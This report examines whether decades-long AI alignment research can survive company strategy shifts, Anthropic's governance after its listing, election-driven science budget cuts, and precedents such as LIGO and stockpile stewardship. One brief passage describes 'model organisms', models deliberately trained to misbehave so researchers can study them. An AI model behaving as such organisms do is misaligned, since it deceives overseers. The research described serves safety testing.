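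If poor results caused the change, we would expect researchers to have reported them beforehand and then moved to other safety work. Google DeepMind's team did both. Anthropic's researchers also moved to other safety work, and Lindsey's reasons are easy to check against the incidents of 2026. Another test is whether organisations with nothing to sell made the same choice. MIRI dropped its theoretical work because its leaders thought there was too little time left. Many researchers at universities and nonprofits have continued with reverse-engineering, but they have less access to the newest models and so less opportunity to do the alternative work.

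Companies will probably also return to long agendas that begin to look tractable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks in 2026 with Goodfire, the interpretability company, about an acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Cammarata, the former OpenAI researcher whose audits made full reverse-engineering look more tractable. If OpenAI ends up paying for research it could have kept, that would suggest that companies respond to results but are poor at waiting for them.

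The two explanations overlap. Anthropic needs monitors now partly because it and its competitors release more capable models every few months. Its researchers can sincerely believe that the urgent work matters most, even if competition determines which work is urgent. Nearly all the publicly stated reasons come from people who made the decisions or left because of them.

Better evidence would include each team's computing budget, the proposals that managers refused, and the number of researchers working on projects with each expected time to payoff, before and after a change. No frontier AI company publishes all of this. The available evidence suggests that commercial pressure probably explains most of what happened at OpenAI and Meta, while research results and safety needs explain more of the changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A funder could have protected Superalignment by guaranteeing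 its computing power, but guaranteed money would probably not have kept Nanda's team on full reverse-engineering, because its members no longer thought it was the best use of their time.

This record allows a rough estimate of whether a 25-year programme would last. Superalignment lasted less than a year, Google DeepMind's team worked for about three years before it changed direction, and Anthropic's worked for about five. That makes three failures in nine years of combined work, or one every three years. These teams are well known partly because they changed, so the true rate is surely lower. But even if four other company teams had each worked for five years without interruption, three failures in 29 years would mean a yearly risk of about 10%, twice the figure assumed earlier. At that rate, a 25-year programme would have about a 7% chance of lasting, even in a company that is certain to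 survive.

### What company researchers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classified 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The most common topics were improving human feedback, which helps companies train useful products, and mechanistic interpretability. Because companies may keep some safety work secret, the researchers also considered how much incentive a company had to study each topic.

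They found three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of more. The first was multi-agent safety, the study of what goes wrong when many AI systems interact. The second was safety by design, which includes attempts to build systems with provable safety properties. The third was "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior.

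Companies have since taken up model organisms. Anthropic reports that it has used them to test its own arguments that its models are safe, though less extensively than it had planned. They proved useful for checking a model before release, which gave the company a reason to fund them. Safety by design, the topic closest to the formal research that RESI's founders want, has no comparable short-term use. The prediction therefore failed for model organisms, which help with current models, and that pattern gives some support to the idea behind the prediction.

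A later study with a wider definition of safety, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and Rosenblat, 2025), identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. It gave less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias or errors in medical advice. Companies therefore do not neglect alignment as a subject. But neither study sorted papers by how long the research would take to pay off, and a paper on "alignment" may describe a training method that a company will use next month.

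### Published goals

A company could try to bind itself by announcing its plans. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists goals with target dates, so that outsiders can see whether the company meets them. Anthropic hopes the publicity will help its departments cooperate. In the May 2026 version, the most distant target date was July 2027, only 14 months away.

Even the roadmap's "moonshot" projects, which concerned security rather than alignment, had deadlines within months. One tested what Anthropic's work would be like under extreme protection against theft, and its first phase was due in May. That month Anthropic moved the deadline to September because it wanted the staff for more immediate security improvements. The company also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it judged that it had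 broadly met the goal, though it had not focused on the physical security in the original plan.

The only goal under the roadmap's alignment heading was to keep Claude's behaviour in line with the document Anthropic calls its constitution. Anthropic retired this goal on 19 October 2026. The company had done much of what it promised, but it had stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks found nothing new. It said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals were most effective.

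A roadmap like this usefully lets outsiders see some redirections. But Anthropic states that its goals may change, and it needs nobody else's approval to change them. It can drop larger promises too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over the company's decision to drop its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. The campaigner Nathan Calvin counted this against Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied with a list of safety decisions that had cost the company money. He defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but a programme that takes 25 years needs protection from that flexibility.

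Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) takes a longer view. Its first aim, which has no deadline, is a world in which "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, with comments from the independent trust that oversees the company. If each report gave the number of people working on research that may take ten years or more to pay off, readers could spot a decline without waiting for an announcement.

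### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in trying to protect its mission legally. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes two steps. The first was to organize as a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The second was to create the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

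Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of shares. The public can buy only one of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

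| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone who buys the listed shares | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
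| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

This should protect Anthropic's research from investors like Nelson Peltz, who helped to close DuPont's laboratory. Even if he bought every listed share, he could not outvote the founders or elect most of the board. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that the arrangement was partly meant to shield the founders from shareholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that it could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it also gives a small group a lot of power.

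But founder control doesn't protect research from the founders' own decisions. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so no other shareholder could have forced him to cut FAIR. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's seven founders, helped create the field of interpretability and leads the company's research on it, yet his team turned away from full decomposition. Most of that change happened before the listing, and nobody outside the company had the votes to demand it, so shareholder pressure is a poor explanation.

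The trust's power also has limits. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in October, when the trust could fill four of the seven seats. One of the four was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie. The prospectus likewise gives the trust a majority of the authorised seats, but this is a majority of the votes only if the trustees fill them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

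Trustees decide who sits on the board, but they do not set research budgets. The company's stated purpose, to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", does not favour decomposing a network over monitoring it, so a trustee could honestly conclude that the December change served the mission. Public benefit status requires directors to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, but it does not say how. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance. Directors could therefore fund a 25-year programme or end one with little legal risk.

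OpenAI's crisis showed that formal power can also fail in practice. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and he was back four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem if they replaced directors against the staff's wishes. After the listing, many employees will own shares they can sell, so they will have more to lose from a decision that lowers the share price.

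The strongest commercial pressure on Anthropic may come from its commitments to buy computing power. Mowshowitz puts these at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue was still growing by 45% a quarter, and the company had $131 billion on hand, so it is in no immediate trouble. But it has to keep growing to pay these bills, whoever controls the votes. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to improve AI. If the company believes this, it will find it hard to keep its best researchers and much of its computing power on a theory that may be useful in 2051.

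The founders have already shown that they will accept some commercial cost. On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. He therefore has a reason to support interpretability, and the votes to protect it. But the pause is a short-term measure, and it makes safety work that is ready soon even more valuable.

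Listing may also lead some of Anthropic's senior researchers to leave. They can now afford to, and earlier research found that companies tend to lose some of their best inventors after going public. The founders will eventually leave too. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough of them have gone, and he sees it as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust in 2026, and Anthropic praised his experience of economic upheaval. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. A 25-year programme that began at Anthropic today would probably outlast the current trustees, and their successors would have no obligation to continue it.

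## Do elections and changes of government cut public science budgets?

Governments are the usual alternative when companies won't pay for slow research. Arrow recommended government funding, and in the study of cancer drugs, essentially every trial longer than 20 years received public funding. But voters can replace a government every few years. A 25-year programme in the United States would run through at least six presidential and twelve congressional elections, any of which could bring in people who want to spend the money elsewhere.

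It is hard to tell how often elections and changes of government cut science budgets, because several things that affect those budgets tend to happen at the same time. A budget may fall because an election is near, a different party has won, a recession has reduced tax revenue, or an administration has suddenly decided to cut it. A research institute can plan for an election date years ahead and save a little for a recession, but it has no warning of a sudden decision.

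### Spending that voters notice

A political budget cycle is a change in the level or make-up of public spending tied to the date of an election. *Political cycles in public expenditure* (Bove, Efthyvoulou and Navas, 2017) traces the idea that elections change the make-up of spending to a 1990 model by the economist Kenneth Rogoff. Voters in the model cannot directly observe how competent a government is, so they judge it by the spending they can see. Before an election, the government therefore moves money from investment to more visible spending. A later version assumes that voters see the whole budget but don't know what politicians care about. A government can then win votes by spending more on whatever voters value most.

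Politicians get little credit for funding research. *The political economy of public research* (Filippetti and Vezzani, 2020) classifies public spending by how soon its benefits arrive and how many people share them. Research pays off late, and its benefits spread across the whole population. A politician can take credit for a local road much more easily than for a discovery, and if the research took 25 years to pay off, the credit would go to someone else.

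Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, tested whether government budgets change before elections, using quarterly data from the EU's 27 member states from 2000 to 2024. They compared the year before each election with other periods, allowing for economic growth, unemployment, debt and lasting differences between countries. Elections had no clear effect on total revenue, but primary spending, which excludes interest on debt, rose by an extra 0.49 percentage points of GDP. More than half of this increase went to a broad category that is mostly transfers and support programmes.

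Public investment also rose slightly, which Rogoff's model does not predict, but this result disappeared when the economists measured quarter-to-quarter changes. They found the cycle only around regularly scheduled elections. Early elections had no comparable effect, perhaps because governments had less time to prepare.

Bove and colleagues studied 22 OECD countries and found that governments also move money between purposes around elections. Social spending, measured as a share of GDP, grew about 0.7 percentage points faster in election years. Military spending grew 1.4 points more slowly in election years in countries outside NATO, and 1.1 points more slowly in the year before an election in NATO members. The military result needs some caution because they found no effect when they treated all the countries alike, and found one only after they separated NATO members and tried a different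 year for them.

In data on up to 107 countries, Veiga and Veiga found that election-time budget increases go mainly to current spending, such as wages, and less to capital projects. Mature democracies rearranged their budgets without changing the totals.

None of these three studies measures research spending. A public laboratory's salaries, supplies and equipment fall under several of the EU study's categories, so its results can't show whether research gained or lost money before elections. The theory gives a reason to expect a loss, but probably a small one. If research lost 1.4 percentage points of growth at each election, as military spending outside NATO did, and never recovered them, its budget after six elections would be about 8% smaller than otherwise, or about three posts for the 40-person team described earlier.

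### Republicans, Democrats and science

The best study of political parties, *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025), measures science budgets but defines them broadly. It uses federal appropriations, the amounts Congress allows agencies to spend, for fiscal years 1980 to 2020. It covers 171 accounts at 27 agencies that paid for science or research, including social science and official statistics. For each account, it records what the president requested, what the House and Senate committees proposed and what became law. It then compares years of Republican and Democratic control, adjusting for the size of the whole federal budget.

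The average account received roughly $150 million more when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, and $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference. Furnas and colleagues suggest this is because most bills there need three-fifths of the votes to end debate, so a spending bill usually needs support from both parties.

The extra money went to medical research as well as defence. Under a Republican House, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, received significantly more, while the Department of Energy seems to have received less. The division of grants between broad fields of research was much the same under both parties, which suggests that peer review kept those choices fairly separate from politics.

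Furnas and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why science appropriations were higher under Republicans. Democrats may have had more competing priorities, such as health care and education, or Republicans may have liked that much of this money goes to private companies through contracts. An alignment group at a university would depend on grants, which made up only 7–24% of science appropriations in most years. But from 1952 to 2019, the average federal funder also paid out about $70 million more in grants a year when Republicans controlled the House.

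These sums support only tentative conclusions. When Furnas and colleagues added further controls, such as inflation, unemployment and the budget deficit, the differences stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. The House also changed hands only four times in the period, so a few unusual years can strongly affect the results. Congress doubled NIH's budget around the turn of the century, while Republicans happened to hold the House, and this may explain much of the NIH result. The data also leave out emergency spending, such as the stimulus that a Democratic Congress passed in 2009, which sharply but briefly increased research grants.

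The study is still good evidence against the belief that Republican victories have usually meant less money for science, but it is weak evidence that future victories will bring more. Furnas and colleagues give the same warning, citing falling trust in science among Republican policymakers and recent proposals for large cuts.

### What recessions do

*Public Investment in R&D in Reaction to Economic Crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2018) tracked government research budgets in 26 OECD countries from 1995 to 2015. A 1% rise in GDP raised public research spending by roughly 0.15–0.2%, and research budgets grew more slowly in recessions. But Europe's most innovative countries, and those outside the EU, tended to spend more on research when the economy was weak, while the rest of Europe tended to spend less.

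The same researchers later extended the data to 29 countries and to 2019. *Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) also separated recessions from other years, which changed the result. Research spending followed the economy when it was growing but, on average, held steady when GDP fell.

This is partly because public laboratories cannot easily dismiss staff and many grants run for several years. Some governments also want to make up for the research that companies cut in a recession. In the ten most innovative countries, public research spending grew about half a percentage point faster for each percentage point that GDP fell.

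That last result may partly reflect reverse causation. The researchers ranked countries by an innovation index from 2020, after the period they studied, and the index counts investment in research. Countries that protected their research budgets in earlier recessions may have ranked higher as a result.

Pellens and colleagues also found that money for universities and government laboratories, where a government would most likely fund alignment theory, depended on the economy, while money for companies' research did not. The effect is modest. Over the whole business cycle, each extra percentage point of GDP growth was associated with about 0.45% more government-financed research, so a country whose growth slowed from 3% to zero would spend about 1.3% less on research than it otherwise would have.

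Some countries' cuts have been much more severe than the averages suggest. After the 2008 financial crisis, Spain and Greece made deep cuts to their public research programmes, while Germany expanded its programmes considerably. Pellens and colleagues found that research spending grew faster after a budget surplus, whatever the state of the economy. A funder choosing between countries should therefore consider each government's finances as well as its enthusiasm for science.

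### Voting systems and second chambers

Some countries spend more on research than others for decades, whoever wins their elections. Filippetti and Vezzani examined whether political institutions explain this, using data from 41 countries between 1981 and 2017. They measured research spending directly, using the share of GDP that governments spend on research.

In theory, proportional voting should help protect science budgets, because when every vote counts equally, a party gains less by directing money to a few closely fought districts and more by paying for things that benefit everyone. A second legislative chamber should help too, because a policy is harder to reverse when both chambers must agree. Large associations, such as national trade unions, may support research because their members make up enough of society to share in its long-run growth.

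The results mostly fit expectations. Public research spending was higher by about 0.04% of GDP in countries with proportional voting, 0.06% in those where large associations were influential, and 0.2% in those with two legislative chambers. Countries with a directly elected head of state spent slightly less, but this link disappeared when Filippetti and Vezzani left out the least democratic countries. Countries with legal limits on total public spending also spent less on public research.

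The figure for second chambers is too large to accept without question. Less innovative OECD countries spend about 0.4% of GDP on public research, so a second chamber would increase that spending by half. The method compares each country with itself over time, and very few countries create or abolish a chamber, so the estimate depends on a few cases. The voting result is also uncertain, because in a smaller group of OECD countries, governments elected under majority rules budgeted more for research.

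Institutions that make a budget hard to cut also make it hard to raise. In 2006 President George W. Bush proposed doubling spending on basic research over ten years. Congress did not provide the money, partly because the parties disagreed, and federal support for research fell in real terms.

The public sector's share of research and development funding has also fallen over decades, and no single election explains the decline. In the average OECD country, it fell from 44.2% in 1981 to 28.3% in 2014. Much of the drop came from companies spending more, but public research also shrank as a share of GDP.

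### Budgets that jump and fall back

In *The politics of federal R&D*, a 2015 Brookings Institution paper, Valdivia and Clark concluded that large increases in one agency's budget do not last, though advocates for science often campaign for them. From 1976 to 2015, US federal research and development spending grew by an average of 5.1% a year, while inflation ran at about 2.4%. Most agencies' budgets changed gradually and tended to return to their long-term trend after a jump.

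The statistical part of Valdivia and Clark's case is shaky. They calculated the kurtosis of the yearly changes, which is 3 for a normal distribution, and found 3.68 for all research and development and 8.28 for basic research. They took high values as a sign that large changes are rare, but high kurtosis usually means that most changes are small and a few are extreme. Basic research, the category closest to alignment theory, may therefore have had the most abrupt jumps.

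The paper's evidence that budget jumps fade is better, though it rests on few cases. The paper reports fewer large changes over three or five years than over one, as one would expect if budgets drift back. NASA landed people on the Moon six times but could not sustain the spending that made the landings possible.

Valdivia and Clark's other main example is NIH. Congress doubled its budget from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then stopped raising it quickly. By 2015, they write, rising costs in medical research had brought its purchasing power nearly back to its level before the doubling.

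At first sight this looks harmless, since NIH had more money for years and ended up roughly where it began. But an agency that pays for research in yearly instalments has already promised most of next year's budget to projects it started earlier. Suppose that every grant lasts four years and costs one unit a year. If *B* is the budget and *N* the number of new grants, then in year *t*

N(t) = B(t) − N(t−1) − N(t−2) − N(t−3)

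The table applies this to a simplified agency whose budget doubles steadily over five years and then stays flat. The figures are rounded.

| Year | Budget | Owed to earlier grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 132 | 90 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 107 | 45 |
| 4 | 174 | 127 | 48 |
| 5 | 200 | 134 | 66 |
| 6 | 200 | 158 | 42 |
| 7 | 200 | 155 | 45 |

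In year 6 the agency starts 36% fewer grants than in year 5, although nobody has cut its budget. If its costs keep rising, the drop is larger.

By the time a budget stops growing, more scientists are also competing for grants. Universities hire scientists and build laboratories during the growth, and students who begin their training in its first year are ready to apply for grants just as it ends. At NIH, the share of applications that won funding fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Many of the people drawn into medical research by the doubling of NIH's budget were then competing for grants the agency could no longer afford.

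The same thing could happen to alignment research if a government suddenly became alarmed about AI. A five-year funding surge would train many new researchers, most of whom would look for their first independent grant after the surge ended.

Unsteady funding especially harms serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. In Soares's example, extra money in one year can make up for a shortfall in another for work that many people can share, but not for the four 25-year pieces. If a shortfall stops one of these pieces for a year, the whole programme finishes a year late, however much money arrives afterwards. Two governments could therefore spend the same total over 25 years, and only the one that spent it evenly would have finished the programme.

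Valdivia and Clark advise agencies to seek steady budget growth rather than campaign for doubling. They also found that an agency's research budget usually rises and falls with its total budget. Agencies that do only a little research tend to keep it inconspicuous, while those that mainly do research advertise its benefits. A small alignment programme inside a large department might also benefit from staying inconspicuous, as long as the department is secure.

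### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration tried to cut science funding far more than any of these patterns would suggest. There was no recession to force cuts, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, which in the 1980–2020 data was associated, if anything, with higher science budgets.

For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, from about $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion. It also proposed cutting NIH by about 40% and NASA's science programmes by nearly half. Congress rejected these proposals early in 2026, giving NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than before, keeping NASA's science budget almost level and slightly increasing NIH's.

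Those totals understate the harm to American science, because the administration also acted without Congress. During 2025 it terminated thousands of grants that agencies had already awarded, often because it objected to the subject, such as diversity or gender, or was in a dispute with the university. A researcher whose grant ended lost all of it, even if the agency's budget fell by only 3%.

The courts restored part of the money. In June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that many of the NIH terminations were illegal and ordered the agency to reinstate the grants. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let NIH stop paying them while the case continued, reasoning that claims for the money probably belonged in a different court. In September another judge ruled that the government had unlawfully ended about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard, and the government appealed.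 Courts also blocked NIH's attempt to cap its payments for universities' overheads at 15% of a grant's direct costs.

Researchers who sue over lost funding and eventually win still have to pay staff while the case is in court. If a laboratory closes before the judgment, winning can restore its money but may not bring back its staff. Grawert (2026), in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding*, argues that arbitrary cuts and attacks on agencies' independence could set American technology, health care and the economy back by decades. It is too early to test a claim that large, but the damage may not be visible in total budget figures.

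The administration also proposed rules that would have given political appointees control of science funding, according to Kovac, in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. By early September 2026 the House had passed a temporary spending bill that would pause the change. Peer review may be why the division of grants between fields has been so stable from one government to the next. If appointees choose the projects, a change of president could redirect an alignment research programme without changing its budget.

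Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, similarly distinguishes Congress from the executive. He traced NSF's position from 2006 to the 2027 budget request and concluded that its standing in the executive branch had collapsed, while the congressional committees that set its budget "never stopped defending it". But those committees kept its budget roughly flat over the two decades, while other laws added to its duties. Widder also criticises the 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation for members of the board that oversees NSF, which he thinks harmed the agency in 2026.

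The events of 2025 suggest estimating the political risk by presidential term. Suppose that at the start of each term there is a 10% chance that the administration will end a particular programme. The programme then has a 53% chance of surviving six terms, which is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 2.6%, roughly half the figure assumed earlier for a surviving host. The 10% is a guess, and a politically controversial programme would face a higher risk. The risk is also shared across federal agencies, because a single administration controls them all, so three programmes at three American agencies are less safe than three in different countries.

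### After the midterm elections

The budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is still unsettled in early December. The House Appropriations Committee finished its bills in June. ACTS's *News from the Hill* (2026) reports that the health bill, which covers NIH, passed the committee on a party-line vote, so its chances in the full House were uncertain.

The Senate's proposals came out after the November elections. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that, unlike the House's, they contain modest increases for NSF and for science at NASA. A summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NASA as a whole $24.9 billion. Republicans led both committees, so party alone does not explain the difference between the chambers.

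Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, warns that Congress has settled neither the amounts nor the wording that would limit the administration's power to delay or redirect the money. For anyone with a multi-year grant, that wording may matter more than a change of a few per cent in the total.

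The *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026) from AIBS, an association of biologists, describes the midterms as reshaping the outlook for science. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. If the current Congress only extends the temporary funding, Democrats could write the rest of the 2027 budget, though it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. They can also tighten the rules on terminating grants and question the officials who terminate them. But a Republican Congress had already rejected the largest cuts, and the administration that terminated the grants stays in office until January 2029.

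## Which public research programmes lasted for decades, and what protected them?

The US National Science Foundation has funded gravitational-wave research under nine presidents and waited 40 years for the first detection. Presidents of both parties also backed the Superconducting Super Collider, another American physics project of the same period, but Congress cancelled it in its seventh year. Comparing the two gives some idea of what can protect a slow public programme from the politics described above.

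### LIGO and the Super Collider

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory of gravity predicts. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, detects them with laser light in four-kilometre tubes at two sites, in Washington state and Louisiana. The Superconducting Super Collider was meant to smash protons together in a ring-shaped tunnel about 54 miles long in Texas.

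| | LIGO | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Years | First federal money in 1975, first detection in 2015, still running | Approved in 1987, cancelled in October 1993 |
| Estimated cost | $211 million in 1991, almost $300 million by 1999 | Just over $4 billion at first, $5.9 billion in 1989, nearly $11 billion in 1993 |
| Reviews | Scientific panels in 1984 and 1986; NSF's governing board in 1984, 1990 and 1994 | Several critical reports from Congress's auditors; a hostile House hearing in June 1993 |
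| Main defenders | NSF, Caltech and MIT, later joined by members of Congress from the two host states | Particle physicists, the Energy Department, President George H. W. Bush and the Texas delegation |
| What decided its fate | The Senate insisted on construction money in 1991, and NSF replaced the management in 1994 | The House refused to pay, citing cost, the deficit and bad management |

Scientific reviewers supported LIGO long before Congress did. In 1984 an advisory committee warned of large risks but recommended a substantial investment, according to SpaceNews. According to *LIGO* (1999), a short history from the American Institute of Physics, NSF asked for construction money in 1990, but both chambers of Congress refused and left $500,000 for research. One House member had asked what the great loss would be if nobody built the observatory. The House refused again in 1991, but the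 Senate approved the full $23.5 million and prevailed.

Some of the opposition to LIGO came from other scientists. The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Tony Tyson, an astrophysicist at Bell Labs, told a House committee that LIGO would not be sensitive enough to detect gravitational waves. He was right about the first version, which found nothing in years of observing from 2002. But the plan that NSF's board approved in 1990 already included a second, more sensitive set of detectors, which detected the waves in 2015. NSF would have closed the project if it had judged LIGO only by its detections, but engineers could measure how sensitive the instruments had become, so NSF could see progress without a discovery.

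LIGO also nearly failed because of bad management. NSF's reviewers found serious problems, and the agency froze spending in 1993. A new director then produced a plan that cost about 40% more. NSF's board approved it in November 1994, which cleared the way for $85 million in funding, as AIP's *Good News for NSF’s Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (1994) reported.

Nobody fixed the Super Collider's accounting and cost problems in time to save it. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) notes that few people thought the science was unworthy. But officials could not show that they had a system for tracking spending accurately, and the estimated cost kept rising. Sherwood Boehlert, who helped lead the House campaign against the collider, called it good science that the country could not afford. Roy Schwitters, the laboratory's former director, told KIII television that the first design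 had left out important parts, and that the resulting low estimate may have been a fatal flaw.

The collider would have lost the House vote even without the members newly elected in 1992. Of the 113 new members who voted, 81 opposed it, and many of them had promised to cut spending. The other members also opposed it, by roughly 200 votes to 115.

Geography probably mattered more. About half the states had bid to host the collider, and most had less reason to support it once Texas won. The space station had many of the same problems, but it supported far more jobs in more places, and it survived the same Congress. LIGO's case is less clear, because Congress approved its construction money five months before NSF announced the two sites. In 1991 several states could still hope to be chosen, but they did not yet have jobs to defend.

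The collider was also much larger than LIGO. It needed $640 million in its last year, more than twice what LIGO cost to build, so cancelling it was an obvious way for Congress to show voters it was serious about the deficit. With only these two cases, we cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of management and geography. Cost overruns are not a fully separate cause either. A Congressional Research Service analysis of 30 large science projects, cited by Inside Science, traced many of the overruns to Congress's own decisions to give projects less than they needed each year.

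Physicists who had hoped to gain from the collider's cancellation were disappointed. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in another branch of physics, was among the collider's most vocal critics, but the American Physical Society's *October 1993* says the decision did not lead to more money for other areas of physics. Alignment researchers who disagree about agendas might consider this if a legislature asks them to testify about one another's budgets.

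LIGO still faces proposed cuts despite its success. For fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed closing one of its two sites and cutting its annual budget from $48 million to $29 million. Patty Murray, a Washington state senator and vice chair of the Appropriations Committee, added a provision to keep both sites open (Cary, *WA senator fighting to save Nobel Prize-winning Tri-Cities observatory*). The final bill gave LIGO at least $49 million (Dalal, *Congress Passes Fiscal Year 2026 Spending Bills for NSF, NASA, and DOE*, 2026). For 2027, the administration again requested $29 million, but with both sites running at a "reduced tempo" (Splice Today, *Science Still Struggling*, 2026).

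### Keeping weapons safe without testing them

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992 but kept thousands of warheads, which change as they age. Scientists needed other ways to tell whether the weapons were still safe and would still work. The resulting programme, called stockpile stewardship, combines inspections of old warheads, laboratory experiments and computer simulations. It is the closest public precedent for long-term safety research on a dangerous technology.

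Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia do most of the research. The government owns their land, buildings and equipment, but a contractor employs the staff and runs each laboratory for a fixed term, which the government can extend. A programme organised this way can change contractors and keep most of its scientists, who stay and get a new employer. AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993, and other companies have run it since.

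The law also requires the directors of the three laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command to each submit a letter assessing the weapons every year. Sandia Lab News reports that employees work on the evidence all year and that other experts, inside and outside the laboratory, review it. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, some letters in the 1990s were only a few pages long and relied heavily on recent testing experience. As that experience becomes more distant, the directors need more evidence from research before they can sign.

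In the United States Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021), Congress also lists preserving the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons as one purpose of the programme. The law requires a regular long-term plan. The *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, covers the next 25 years.

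None of this guarantees the money, because Congress still votes on it every year, but Congress has been generous. The account that pays for the programme received about $6.4 billion in 2010, when the Obama administration promised the laboratories more money, partly to win senators' votes for an arms treaty with Russia. The account received about $15.3 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2021), and $19.11 billion in 2024, according to the 2024 edition. That is roughly three times the 2010 figure before adjusting for inflation. Much of the growth went to making and refurbishing warheads, which the same account pays for, so research funding may not have tripled.

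The National Ignition Facility, the programme's giant laser at Livermore, cost about three times its first estimate and missed its 2012 target for ignition, the point at which a fusion experiment releases more energy than the laser delivers. Unlike the Super Collider, it survived, and it achieved ignition in December 2022 (NNSA, 2023). *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Congress increased funding for this line of research by 14.7%, to $803 million, for fiscal year 2026.

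The annual duty to assess the weapons probably helped, because officials could not cancel the research without saying how else they would assess them. But Congress may have imposed the duty, and paid for the laser, because it already cared far more about nuclear weapons than about particle physics. A government that cared less about alignment could pass a similar law and then underfund the laboratories.

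### When governments stopped paying for AI

AI research has lost public funding before. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of the field by James Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids. Lighthill argued that methods which solved toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities a computer had to search would grow far too quickly. The council cut its support, and AI research continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, after Japan announced an ambitious computing project.

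Lighthill was largely right about the methods of the time. But one council provided so much of the money that a single report could set back almost the whole field, including ideas he had not shown to be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, who had studied neural networks at Edinburgh, moved to the United States after struggling to find support in Britain.

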